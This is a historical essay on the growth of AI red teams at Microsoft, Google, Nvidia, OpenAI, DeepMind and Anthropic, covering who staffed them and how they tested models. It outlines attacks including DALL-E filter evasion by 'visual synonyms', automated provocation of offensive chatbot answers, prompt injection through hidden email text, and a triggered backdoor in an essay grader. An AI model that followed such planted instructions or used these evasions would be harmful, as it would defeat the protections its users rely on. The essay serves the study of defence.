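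The tool mattered for staffing because it reduced how much machine learning a hacker needed to know. Pearce told security staff that researchers had already done the mathematics, and that the staff only had to get their data into the right format. He did not think this could replace the data scientists, and said he was not the best data scientist himself.

It made attacking machine learning easier for criminals too. When the interviewer raised this, Pearce had no good answer beyond saying that attackers would develop such methods anyway and that companies should prepare. He also said that attacking machine learning was "not really on the radar of attackers" yet, although Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years. Anderson's explanation partly reconciles the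 two claims. People who sneak banned posts past a filter are attacking a machine-learning model, often without knowing it, but they do it by guesswork. He had not seen widespread use of the algorithmic methods his own team practised, and thought criminals would turn to them only when guesswork stopped being easier.

### A catalogue for two professions

In their 2020 survey paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed that researchers register new attacks on machine learning in ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which MITRE records how intruders behave. Security analysts would then see old and new kinds of attack in one place. That October, Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a separate catalogue in the same format.

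The format is a table in which each column is a tactic, something the attacker wants to achieve, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving it. Siva Kumar gave the example of an attacker who wants initial access to a machine-learning system. The attacker can send a deceptive email to one of its engineers, a technique any security analyst would recognise, or plant a hidden flaw in a ready-made model of the kind engineers download from the internet, which many analysts would not have considered. The table puts both in the same column.

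Microsoft and MITRE included only techniques they had found to work against systems in commercial use. Some of the case studies barely involve machine learning. In one, a badly configured code repository let an outsider register an account at the facial-recognition company Clearview AI and access its passwords and about 70,000 video samples. According to the case-study page, the outsider used no adversarial machine learning.

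Mikel Rodriguez, who led the work at MITRE, hoped that a common language would help organisations work together. Microsoft wrote that the matrix was mainly for security analysts, that securing machine learning was a problem for information security, and that analysts should not have to learn a new framework. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey in which more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK, so copying it was a sensible way to reach analysts. But data scientists had to adapt much more than analysts did, because they had to describe their subject in security's terms. The catalogue, which MITRE has since renamed ATLAS, is still in use, and Siva Kumar has called it a "Rosetta Stone for security professionals".

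### A small pool of recruits

The matrix also gave Microsoft a rough idea of how many people were interested. Its makers opened an online discussion group, and about 150 people joined in the first four days. Siva Kumar joked that he had expected to spend his time there exchanging emails with his counterpart at MITRE. Some members were philosophers and many were presumably just curious, so the number who could attack a commercial model must have been much smaller.

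Academics were plentiful by comparison. Anderson counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. Few security practitioners read them, and he thought much of the research did not meet businesses' needs. Pearce found that security people lost interest when he mentioned machine learning because they assumed it meant mathematics, and admitted that he might once have done the same. Jobs were also scarce, since few organisations in Microsoft's survey were ready to assign staff to the problem.

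Microsoft therefore recruited partly through acquaintances. Siva Kumar had known Anderson professionally for years, and Anderson and Minnich had both worked at Sandia and Mandiant. On the podcast in January 2021, Siva Kumar said the team was hiring and asked for developers. Giorgio Severi, who gave the 2021 talk with Pearce, was then a doctoral student at Northeastern University. He now works on the AI Red Team, according to Microsoft's *Giorgio Severi*. Pearce soon left for Nvidia.

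Microsoft also tried to enlarge the pool of people who could do this work. In 2021 it sponsored a competition with prizes for getting malware or phishing pages past machine-learning detectors. The organisers added the phishing half that year to attract people with little experience of malware. Christopher Cottrell, who led Nvidia's AI red team, said in Microsoft's announcement that the security community lacked practical knowledge of how to attack or secure AI. Microsoft later reported that the number of participants had doubled from the year before, but did not give a figure.

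### What "interdisciplinary" meant

The BlueHat Podcast (2023), also produced by Microsoft, credits Siva Kumar with assembling "an interdisciplinary group of researchers and engineers". That description is fair for the years before 2022 if the disciplines are security and machine learning. People in the two fields had different training, tools and vocabulary, and Pearce and Anderson each said how much they had to learn from the other field.

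There is little sign of a third discipline on the team. When Microsoft called securing AI "a team sport" in December 2021, it listed AI researchers, machine-learning engineers, security architects and security analysts. Legal expertise still came from outside. Siva Kumar gave a talk on the legal risks of attacking machine-learning systems, *Smashing the ML Stack for Fun and Lawsuits* (2021), with Kendra Albert, his earlier co-author from Harvard, and he wrote about insuring such systems with a professor at Harvard Business School. Pearce's data scientists and engineers are unnamed, so one of them could have had a less usual background, but neither he nor Anderson mentioned such a person when describing what the team could do. A newer Microsoft job advertisement, *AI Security and Safety Researcher*, also calls the team interdisciplinary and lists "Safety & Responsible AI experts" alongside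 the hackers and machine-learning researchers.

The team was already encountering problems that such experts study. Pearce said in 2021 that he had used Counterfit to make language models produce racist or impolite text. He also said that people could extract personal information from GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. He treated both as things an attacker could force a model to do. Anderson divided the risks of machine learning into poor accuracy, unfairness and deliberate attack, and said that his group dealt with the last. Other teams at Microsoft were responsible for problems that involved no attacker, such as a face detector that worked better for some people than for others.

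## Fairness, policy and language-model testers, 2019 to 2022

A team of testers at Google specialized in unfairness, which Hyrum Anderson's group at Microsoft left to other teams. The members on record came from policy, user research and diversity work, and they mostly looked for failures that involve no attacker. Even so, Google was calling their work red-teaming by 2022.

### Google's fairness testers

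Google used its own employees for this before it had a formal programme. Before its voice assistant launched in 2016, a group of them checked how it handled questions about race and gender and found 28 problems, as Abril reported in *How This Google Team Is Trying to Make the Company’s Products More Inclusive* (2019).

Jen Gennai, who had led user research in Google's trust and safety department, founded a product fairness testing team before she helped write the company's AI principles in 2017, according to a Google conference biography, *Jen Gennai*. If so, Google's fairness testing predates the AI red teams at Facebook and Microsoft. In 2018 she set up Responsible Innovation, a central team that reviewed projects against the new principles. That December, Google listed its members as user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers,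 and legal experts. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the team started with half a dozen full-time staff, so many of these specialists must have been part-timers.

The testing programme within Responsible Innovation was called ProFair, short for "proactive algorithmic product fairness". Its programme manager, Anne Peckham, told Tech Brew that the testers first worked out what a product was for, who was meant to use it, who else might, and where it could treat people unfairly. They then planned a test around sensitive characteristics such as religion, gender or sexual orientation. For an image classifier, they would check whether it worked equally well on different skin tones.

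Overall accuracy can hide such a gap. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test photographs show light-skinned people and 100 show dark-skinned people. A model that is right for 98% of the first group and 70% of the second gets 952 photographs right, or about 95%.

The testers looked for such gaps either by assembling an adversarial dataset, which is a set of examples chosen to make the model fail, or by meeting for a live session in which they all tried to break the product. A tester who saw a worrying result in a live session would ask colleagues to try to produce it in another way. ProFair then evaluated the results and worked on remedies with the team that had submitted the product. The remedies could include more representative training data, clearer controls for users, a focus group, or a model card, which is a short document describing a model's purpose and test results.

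Google has published few results from these tests. One of the better examples concerns machine translation. Software translating Spanish into English often has to choose between "he" and "she" because the Spanish sentence has no pronoun. Google researchers built a dataset from Wikipedia biographies to measure how often translation software chose wrongly, and asked for the dataset itself to be tested for fairness. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), reviewers and testers examined the choice of Wikipedia, the balance of men and women, the shortage of biographies of non-binary people, and the coverage of non-Western names. A social scientist is at least as well placed as an engineer to ask such questions about whom a dataset represents.

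In March 2022, or close to it, Google profiled three of the people who did this work:

- Peckham had once wanted to be a librarian, then became interested in political science research and started out as a programme assistant.
- N'Mah Y., an analyst, had studied Middle East studies and Spanish. She designed and ran fairness tests and trained other employees to do the same.
- Cherish Molezion, also an analyst, had a master's degree in public policy and administration. She had worked on trademarks, business operations and diversity at Google before joining Responsible Innovation.

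None of the three mentioned a background in computer security or machine learning. Peckham had assumed there was no room for her in the field, and the profile stresses that people without computer science degrees are welcome. In Google's *Building fairness, trust and safety into machine learning*, the fairness researcher Jamila Smith-Loud gave a reason for hiring such people. She said engineers sometimes treated fairness as a mathematical problem and had lacked the means to analyse a technology's social implications and history.

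ProFair also relied on volunteers. In late 2021 Google trained more than 70 employees in 40 offices as advisers on its principles, and a year later it had 423, who could spend up to a fifth of their working time on the programme. Google emphasised people whose points of view were underrepresented in the technology industry, so it was choosing these testers partly for their life experience. That is different from choosing them for their discipline, although companies tend to use "diverse" and "interdisciplinary" interchangeably.

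ProFair was less independent than the military red teams that the Defense Science Board admired. Product teams asked for its help and could presumably avoid it by not asking. Google wrote in 2021 that its cloud, image search and YouTube teams had used the service, but like Microsoft it would not tell Tech Brew what share of its projects received such help. Google was stricter about large language models. In 2021 a council of senior executives ruled that the company could not launch one without a full review against its AI principles, and LaMDA, its experimental chatbot, had been through eleven reviews by the end of 2022.

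Google's name for this work changed faster than the work itself. In March 2021, its staff ran a public workshop on the method, listed as Mozilla Festival's *Responsible Innovation* (2021), and called it "adversarial testing" from the user's perspective. Google's 2022 progress update described building "centralized experience in red-teaming", and Tech Brew presented ProFair that year as Google's counterpart to Microsoft's AI red team. Much of the disagreement over when Google started an AI red team depends on whether ProFair counts as one.

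### The policy case for red teams

While Google was hiring policy graduates to test products, AI policy researchers were arguing that every developer should have a red team. In April 2020 almost 60 people from 30 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and several universities, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which listed many ways for AI companies to back up their promises. Its starting point was that more than 80 organisations had published principles for AI, but outsiders had little means of checking whether anyone followed them. It compared this with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, standards and institutions behind them, and an aircraft manufacturer's publicity would not be enough.

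One argument for red teams was that developers often fail to foresee how their systems will go wrong, through accident or misuse, and people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Another was that a red team gives outsiders some reason to believe a company's claims about safety. The second argument is weaker, because outsiders need to know what the red team does and whether anyone acts on its findings. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that red teams provide this benefit only to the extent that their methods work and the company shows that it uses them. In 2020 neither Facebook nor Microsoft had published enough for outsiders to judge whether their red teams met these conditions.

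They wrote that "a growing number of industry labs" had dedicated red teams, but named none, and said that good practice was at an early stage. They thought few developers had expertise in adversarial machine learning or in threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how). Two months earlier, Siva Kumar and colleagues had named Facebook as the only company with an AI red team. Neither group gave a count, so the two statements mostly show how little even well-connected people knew about other companies' teams.

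Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers run red-team exercises and share their methods and tools. They also wanted red teamers from different companies to form a professional community around some narrow area of AI. Smaller firms could then use testers they could not afford alone, and members would learn of attacks on other companies' systems. Trade secrets were the main obstacle. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, had much to gain from pooling their knowledge but strong commercial reasons not to. The community might also settle on one way of testing and miss the same flaws in every company's systems.

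Although policy researchers, lawyers and social scientists helped write it, the paper discussed red teams only for safety and security. A footnote explained that those were the fields its contributors knew. For bias, the paper proposed a different method, borrowed from the software industry's bug bounties. Users who noticed bias had often gone to the press or social media, and a bounty would give them a reason to tell the company.

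### Twitter tries a bias bounty

In the summer of 2021, Twitter's machine-learning ethics team ran what Tech Brew called the first bug bounty for AI bias. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, had a doctorate in political science and had led responsible AI work at the consulting firm Accenture. She organised the contest with Jutta Williams, a product manager, and held it with the AI Village at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas.

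The target was a model that Twitter had used to crop photos for previews. It predicted which part of a photo people would look at first, and Twitter kept that part. In 2020 users noticed that the crop often seemed to keep a white face and cut out a Black one. Twitter's researchers then found a modest bias, and the company largely stopped cropping photos this way. For the bounty, it released the model's code and invited entrants to demonstrate harms that its researchers had missed.

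Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He started with computer-generated faces and altered them to raise the model's score, which predicted how likely people were to look at them. The altered faces tended to become slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The method closely resembles the evasion attacks that Will Pearce's team ran at Microsoft to make a model fail, but Kulynych used it to find out which features the model scored highly.

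The contest therefore combined the two traditions. A political scientist set the problem, the contest was held at a hackers' convention, and the winner needed machine-learning skill. But the target was a single model that Twitter had mostly abandoned, so the company had much less to lose by being open about it than about a product it depended on.

### Outside testers at OpenAI

Companies that built general-purpose models had a harder problem because testers could not list everything such a model might do, as they could for a photo-cropping model. A general-purpose model writes or draws whatever a user requests, and the possible harms range from racist jokes to bad chemistry advice.

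Before DALL-E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures, OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments of the text generator GPT-3 and the programming model Codex. It first used an outside red team for DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In February 2022, before the release, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws, Vox reported in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). This was a change from GPT-3, which some companies were already using commercially while outside scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team had told Vox that this order might need to change.

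OpenAI chose these testers for their expertise in particular fields. They examined bias, harassment, misinformation and copyright, among other subjects. Like a security team, they also found ways around defences. They got past OpenAI's block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of something harmless that looks like the forbidden thing, such as red liquid in place of blood. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

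Other problems appeared without an attacker. A plain request for a picture of a lawyer or a flight attendant produced gender and racial stereotypes, and Machine Learning Times reported that the red team thought the system's pictures of people were too biased for the public. Such problems are harder to fix than a gap in a filter. When OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, the model generated fewer pictures of women overall. Later in 2022 OpenAI began adjusting the system's behaviour when a request for a picture of a person did not specify race or gender, and said that users in its own evaluation were 12 times more likely to describe the results as diverse.

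The red team also advised OpenAI to let only trusted users try DALL-E 2 at first, and OpenAI agreed, starting with about 400 people. Few published red-team exercises from these years are known to have affected a release so directly. Google was more cautious with Imagen, its picture generator. It recruited "product experts" as red teamers, found similar stereotypes through internal assessments, and decided not to release the model to the public without further safeguards.

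Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for using outsiders: they discover new risks, test defences, contribute specialist knowledge, and make the results more credible because they are independent. The point about credibility is only partly convincing, since OpenAI chose the testers and decided what to publish. OpenAI assembled the DALL-E 2 testers for one product rather than as a standing team, as it later did with more than 50 experts for GPT-4. This let it draw on many disciplines without employing anyone from them.

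### One model testing another

Human testers are expensive and can write only a limited number of questions, so DeepMind, Google's sister company, tried using a language model as the red team. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) quoted Peter Lee's apology for Tay, in which he admitted a "critical oversight". They aimed to reduce the number of such oversights.

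The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model. The researchers gave a second copy of Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it continued the list. They collected half a million questions this way and put them to the chatbot. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

The researchers raised that rate by training the questioner to provoke offensive answers. One version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A high success rate can therefore mean that a red team has found the same weakness many times.

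The automated method still depended on people. Its classifier had learned what "offensive" means from conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke earlier chatbots, so it reproduced those workers' judgments and blind spots. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure, and recommended their method as a supplement to human testing. The method did find failures that people might not look for. Only 2.3% of the questions in the first batch were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those the paid workers had written, so it was good at finding innocent questions that drew offensive replies. With other prompts, the researchers got the chatbot to give out real phone numbers, including those of hospitals, as its own contact details.

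### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, hired testers from the general public. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Mechanical Turk workers were paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Two of the study's researchers, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark, had also contributed to the 2020 policy report while at OpenAI.

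Anthropic told the workers to "make the AI behave badly". A worker picked a topic, described the plan in a sentence or two, and started a conversation. At each turn the assistant offered two answers and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic left the definition of harm to the workers. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, most of them on discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, or unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating.

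Only 115 of the 324 testers filled in a survey about themselves. Of those, 52% were women, 82% were white, and about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. Only one identified as Hispanic, and none was under 25. About 50 of the 324 made some 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. Some of them had found that they could earn more by reusing a template that asked for an insulting word, beginning with a given letter, for some group.

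The study compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes. The first was a plain language model, and the second was the same model given examples of helpful and harmless conversations to imitate. The other two relied on a scoring model that Anthropic had trained on the workers' choices between answers. In "rejection sampling", the assistant generated 16 answers, and the worker saw the two that scored best for harmlessness. In "reinforcement learning from human feedback", Anthropic trained the assistant to produce answers that scored better.

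The main result was that assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while size made little difference to the other three kinds. The assistant that used rejection sampling was the hardest to attack overall, though often because it avoided answering.

The result about size appears in the scores from the scoring model, which the human-feedback assistants had been trained to raise, as the researchers noted. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The larger assistants may have been safer, or they may have been better at getting high scores, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

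It was also hard to say what a successful attack was. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings with the attacker's using Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often pairs of raters agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters agreed in about three cases out of four.

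Some workers had asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that nobody involved had the expertise to be sure whether the answers would have worked, and suggested hiring specialist organisations to test such subjects. They also noticed that no worker had asked the assistant to write harmful code, although it had been trained on a good deal of Python, and thought specialists might have tried. Anthropic's staff had informally found that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, but this attack was missing from the data.

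Before the study, the researchers also interviewed trust and safety professionals about protecting people who read disturbing material all day. On their advice, Anthropic put warnings in the instructions and gave the reviewers a shared chat channel so that they would not be working alone. Microsoft's security operations had not needed such measures, since taking over a server does not usually upset the person doing it.

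Brundage and colleagues had proposed sharing methods, but Anthropic went further and published the attacks. Its researchers wrote that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, because the material is offensive and may embarrass the company. They also conceded that they had decided to publish largely on their own, probably without hearing from people in other disciplines who should have had a say. The first item on their list of open questions was "Who should red team and why?"

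### Adversaries, findings and judges

Security teams could readily answer that question because they knew they were imitating a criminal or a foreign government with something to gain. ProFair's testers mostly imitated ordinary users who meant no harm and might be harmed themselves. The testers of DALL-E 2 and of Anthropic's assistant fell in between. They played someone who deliberately asks for a harmful picture or text, which takes persistence and imagination but no access to a network. Such a person is closer to the Facebook user who reposts a banned picture than to the hackers Microsoft had in mind.

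The two lines of work also needed different evidence. A security team can stop after one successful break-in, because it proves that a break-in is possible. One misread face proves very little about fairness, because every classifier makes mistakes. The tester needs a sample and some statistics to show that the classifier makes more of them for one group than for another. Like a break-in, a single offensive answer from a chatbot shows that the failure is possible, but a company deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how often it will produce such text and how bad the text is.

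The hardest part was judging how bad a result was. Microsoft's red team could tell whether it had overloaded a server, even if the owners might dispute how much that mattered, but Anthropic's raters often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Gillespie and colleagues point out that Anthropic's untrained workers had to act as both attackers and judges. The choice of testers also affects what a group looks for. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that crowds with limited time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce and could leave more complex ones untested. Handpicked experts set different priorities and explored them in more detail, and automated red teams were limited by the kinds of offence in their training data.

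No single profession could cover all this. A hacker can get past a filter but may miss a stereotype that a sociologist would notice, and neither can say whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work. By the end of 2022 the companies had found people for each of these jobs, but usually not in the same team. Google's Responsible Innovation team had included social scientists and lawyers since 2018, OpenAI brought in subject-matter experts for one product at a time, and Microsoft's AI red team still consisted, as far as anyone has documented, of security specialists and machine-learning engineers.

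## The model spreads to Nvidia and Google, 2021 to 2023

By 2021 other organisations had followed Facebook and Microsoft. In a conference talk that year, *AI Red Teaming*, Polyakov gave eight examples of organisations with an AI red team: Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Bosch, MITRE, the US Department of Defense and Adversa AI, a start-up he had founded. Bosch, the German engineering group, was the only large company from outside the United States. Polyakov named no Chinese company, but his slide ended in "etc", so the omission is only weak evidence that Chinese companies had no AI red teams.

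A name on the slide doesn't prove much either. Polyakov's types of AI red team included ordinary security researchers who had become interested in AI and consultants who sold advice. OpenAI was on the list, although it did not use an outside red team until 2022. The evidence for Nvidia is better.

### Nvidia's team

Christopher Cottrell was already leading Nvidia's AI red team in 2021, when Microsoft quoted him in the announcement of its hacking competition. Interest inside Nvidia goes back at least to that spring. Nvidia's *Nathan Schwartz* describes an intern on the product security team, due to graduate in May 2021, who wrote about a simulated environment for practising attacks on AI systems. He had a qualification in offensive security and wanted a career in red teaming. Nvidia's AI red team therefore probably began in 2021 or slightly earlier, close to the people who tested the security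 of the company's products.

Will Pearce, who was still at Microsoft in mid-2021, did not found Nvidia's AI Red Team. By 2022, Swiss Cyber Storm, a security conference, was introducing him as a researcher on the team, and he went on to lead it, according to a later Black Hat biography.

His colleague Joseph Lucas had served in the US Army, including at Cyber Command, which runs the military's hacking and network defence. Nvidia's *Joseph Lucas* also lists degrees in mathematics and computer science, so he joined with some training relevant to both security and machine learning. Rich Harang joined Nvidia in August 2022 as an AI security architect. Black Hat's *Rich Harang* (2024) lists a doctorate in statistics and a career spent mostly using machine learning to detect malware, much like Hyrum Anderson's. His title suggests that he worked alongside the red team, not necessarily on it.

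### Four phases, three professions

Pearce and Lucas (2023), in *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, published that June, described a team of "offensive security professionals and data scientists". Those were the two professions on Microsoft's team. What they added was a framework that divided the assessment of a machine-learning system into four phases and matched each to the people best equipped for it:

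| Phase | What the testers do | Who is equipped for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Find out what the system consists of and how to reach it | Offensive security staff |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Look for ordinary flaws in software and networks | Offensive security staff |
| Model vulnerabilities | Try evasion, data poisoning, model extraction, and attacks that reveal training data | Machine-learning researchers |
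| Harm and abuse | Ask who could misuse the model, whether it is biased, and whether it suits the place where people will use it | Responsible AI staff |

Nvidia preferred to put the skills for each phase "on the same or adjacent teams", because people learned from each other. Its hackers had co-authored academic papers, and its data scientists had received credit for entries in the public register of software flaws.

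The fourth phase departs most from Microsoft's design. Anderson's group had left unfairness to other departments, but Nvidia put it in the same framework as stolen passwords and counted a model that reflects badly on the company as a risk for the security department to report. Pearce and Lucas admitted that many security people found harm-and-abuse scenarios unfamiliar. They hoped that a shared framework would push technical staff to think about such scenarios, or at least give the company's ethics teams access to the security team's tools.

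But the team members Pearce and Lucas described cover only the first three phases. Hackers can do the reconnaissance and find the technical flaws, and data scientists can attack the model. The word "adjacent" could include responsible AI specialists in another department, and Pearce and Lucas did not say the red team employed any.

One of their examples shows why they wanted the phases handled together. In *prompt injection*, a language model is given text as data but follows it as an instruction. Some developers had connected language models to a command that runs any text it receives as program code, so an attacker who got the model to write malicious code could have the server run it. Such a system has two faults, and fixing one leaves the other in place. A machine-learning researcher would notice that the model is too easy to manipulate, while a security engineer would notice that the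 program runs unchecked input.

Pearce and Lucas also suggested scenarios for a company to talk through. In one, a model performs poorly in certain regions. In another, a customer asks about personal data that the company has already used to train several models. A hacker or a data scientist could not settle either problem alone, and a privacy lawyer would be more useful than either of them for the second. The framework is a way of sorting work, and Pearce and Lucas did not report results from any operation that had used it.

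### When Google's team began

Google's security red team was more than ten years old when the company first wrote about its AI red team. In *Google's AI Red Team*, published on 19 July 2023, Daniel Fabian announced a report on the AI team and said that Google was publishing information about it "for the first time". Fabian, a former penetration tester, headed Google's red teams. SecurityWeek's *Google Creates Red Team to Test Attacks Against AI Systems* treated the announcement as the team's creation, and Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023) did much the same.

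Sources that give a founding date disagree by about a year:

- ZDNET's *Hacking AI?*, from August 2023, says that Google created the team "about a year and a half ago", which would be early 2022.
- Shrivastava (2023), in *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI*, an article for Forbes, says that Google established a separate team "earlier this year".
- Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2025) mentions lessons from "two years of AI red teaming", which also points to 2023.

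Early 2022 seems more likely to me than it would if ZDNET were the only evidence.

 

*Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023), the report Google published with the announcement, credits past operations with helping to anticipate attacks that were happening by then. That would be a lot for a team only a few months old to have done. The 2023 dates could also refer to the announcement, or to a reorganisation that made an existing group separate. The evidence for all of this is weak, because the dates are in the words of journalists or a podcast host, and Fabian himself wrote only that Google had adapted red teaming to new technology "over the past decade". Tech Brew's earlier date of 2019 makes sense only if ProFair, Google's fairness-testing programme, counts as an AI red team.

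### Pairing hackers with model attackers

In Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team*, Fabian explained why Google needed a second team. Attacking machine learning took detailed knowledge that the security red team had never needed, and he thought it would be hard to find people who could "both hack into systems and poison models". Google therefore paired specialists from the two fields and put both teams under him. Microsoft had found someone with both skills in Pearce, but only after he had spent years teaching himself machine learning.

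Fabian and Crisp give an example that combines the two skills. A student gets access to a model that grades essays and trains it a little further, until it gives the best grade to any essay containing the word "serendipity". This is a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input. The attack takes a hacker to reach the model and someone who can retrain it without spoiling its other answers. In a fictional exercise that Fabian described to Help Net Security, the security red team compromises an employee and gets into Google's internal systems, and the AI team then plants the backdoor.

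The defence needs less new knowledge than the attack. In the interview quoted by ZDNET, Fabian said the protections against backdoors were "classic security best practices", such as restricting access and guarding against malicious insiders. Anderson had reached the same conclusion at Microsoft two years earlier.

The AI team also worked more slowly, because it often had to research whether an attack from an academic paper would work on a real product. Hackers who find a weakness can usually try to exploit it at once.

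Some newer attacks required much less expertise. Fabian and Crisp imagined an email service that uses a language model to detect scams. A scammer adds white text on a white background, invisible to the recipient, telling the model to classify the message as legitimate. Pearce and Nick Landers had needed to train a copy of Proofpoint's filter to do much the same, but this scammer needs only one sentence and loses nothing if the attempt fails.

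### Where Google's team got its ideas

Each exercise started with an imaginary attacker who had a specific identity, abilities and goals. Security red teams can base the attacker on real intrusions, but few attacks on machine learning were known, so Fabian's AI team added its own guesses about what attackers would try next.

Google's AI Red Team got information on real attackers from two other Google groups, the Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant (the security company where Anderson and Amanda Minnich had once worked). DeepMind supplied research on new attacks. Google's blog post also lists "content abuse red teaming in Trust & Safety" as a source, but the corresponding sentence in the longer report leaves it out. So Google's trust and safety department had its own red teamers by mid-2023, and the AI Red Team consulted them as a separate group. Royal Hansen, the Google vice president responsible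 for privacy, safety and security engineering, said in an interview with Venables (2023) in *The Prompt* that the two teams had worked together to prevent content abuse.

In 2023, Fabian and Crisp of Google's security staff also tried to define "red teaming". They reserved the term for a full simulation in which the team plays a particular attacker with a particular goal. They called the search for individual prompts that make a language model produce something undesirable "adversarial testing", and they wanted the engineers who built a product to do it. By this definition, neither ProFair's sessions nor the work of Anthropic's crowdworkers was red teaming, although Google had called ProFair's method adversarial testing in 2021 and red-teaming in 2022.

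The distinction may not have held in practice. Shrivastava, who interviewed Fabian, wrote that Fabian's AI team tested Google's chatbot, Bard, for offensive content before the company added features such as new languages. Either the team did both kinds of work or Shrivastava described two teams as one.

### Rodriguez and the "team of teams"

DeepMind had its own security team, ReBl (short for "red/blue"), which combined attack and defence. Mikel Rodriguez, who had led MITRE's work on the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, was running it by August 2023. Fabian's team concentrated on products, while ReBl's job, according to Black Hat's *Mikel Rodriguez* (2024), was to test foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products.

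Rodriguez's biographies show a doctorate in computer vision and a long record in US defence. ORNL's *Mikel Rodriguez PhD* calls him the founding technical architect of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. According to RSA Conference's *Dr. Mikel Rodriguez*, he led the AI red team of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center while working at MITRE. Polyakov's 2021 list has separate entries for MITRE and the Department of Defense, so it may count one team twice.

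Before he joined DeepMind and ran a team inside the company, Rodriguez had argued in MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure* for an independent team outside any single company or government agency, to keep sensitive data secure and bring a fresh perspective. He acknowledged there that most of the important systems were proprietary and that companies did much of the best research. An outside team would have depended on those companies for access. Rodriguez had that access at DeepMind, but without the independence he had recommended. He returned to MITRE in 2025.

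In August 2023, he and Fabian gave a talk with two colleagues at DEF CON, the hackers' convention. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, subtitled "A team of teams approach", set out who should test what. If a product only offers access to a model, a conventional red team may be enough. While a model is in development, hackers attack the computers and suppliers behind it, machine-learning red teamers join the research to anticipate threats, and others test the model's answers. A product with a model built into it needs all of these groups.

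The other two speakers were Thomas Brunner, who had researched attacks on machine-learning systems whose workings the attacker cannot see, and Sarah Hodkinson, a programme manager who led red teams for research on models that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Hodkinson described her field as AI ethics, with a focus on misuse and abuse. No known member of Microsoft's or Nvidia's AI red teams had previously presented themselves that way.

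The speakers listed machine-learning expertise, an attacker's mindset and a product in use to attack as the ingredients for a machine-learning red team. They did not list ethics. They addressed their closing appeal for "diverse skill sets" to the wider community. Google mostly met the need for many disciplines by having several specialised teams cooperate, an arrangement that *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) still describes. A social scientist could therefore contribute without belonging to the AI Red Team.

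### The same people in different jobs

Daniel Rohrer, Nvidia's vice president of software security, told Shrivastava that the number of security professionals who knew how to attack AI was "vanishingly small". The careers of two who did, Pearce and Landers, support this. Pearce went from Silent Break Security to Microsoft and then to Nvidia. Landers led the red team at Silent Break, according to SANS's *Nick Landers*. The two later founded Dreadnode, which sells tools for attacking AI and for using AI in attacks.

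Pearce recalled in *Dreadnode*, an interview published by Dreadnode investor Decibel, that he and Landers first took up machine learning because they kept finding it in the networks they were paid to break into. Their work on the Proofpoint filter lacked "any of the normal academic rigor, but it worked".

The AI Village, which had hosted Twitter's bias bounty in 2021, was the closest thing the field had to a meeting place. Pearce and Lucas helped design and run its hacking contest at DEF CON in 2022. The organisers put the challenges on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete. Nvidia reported more than 3,000 competitors from over 70 countries, though few companies would pay people to attack models full-time.

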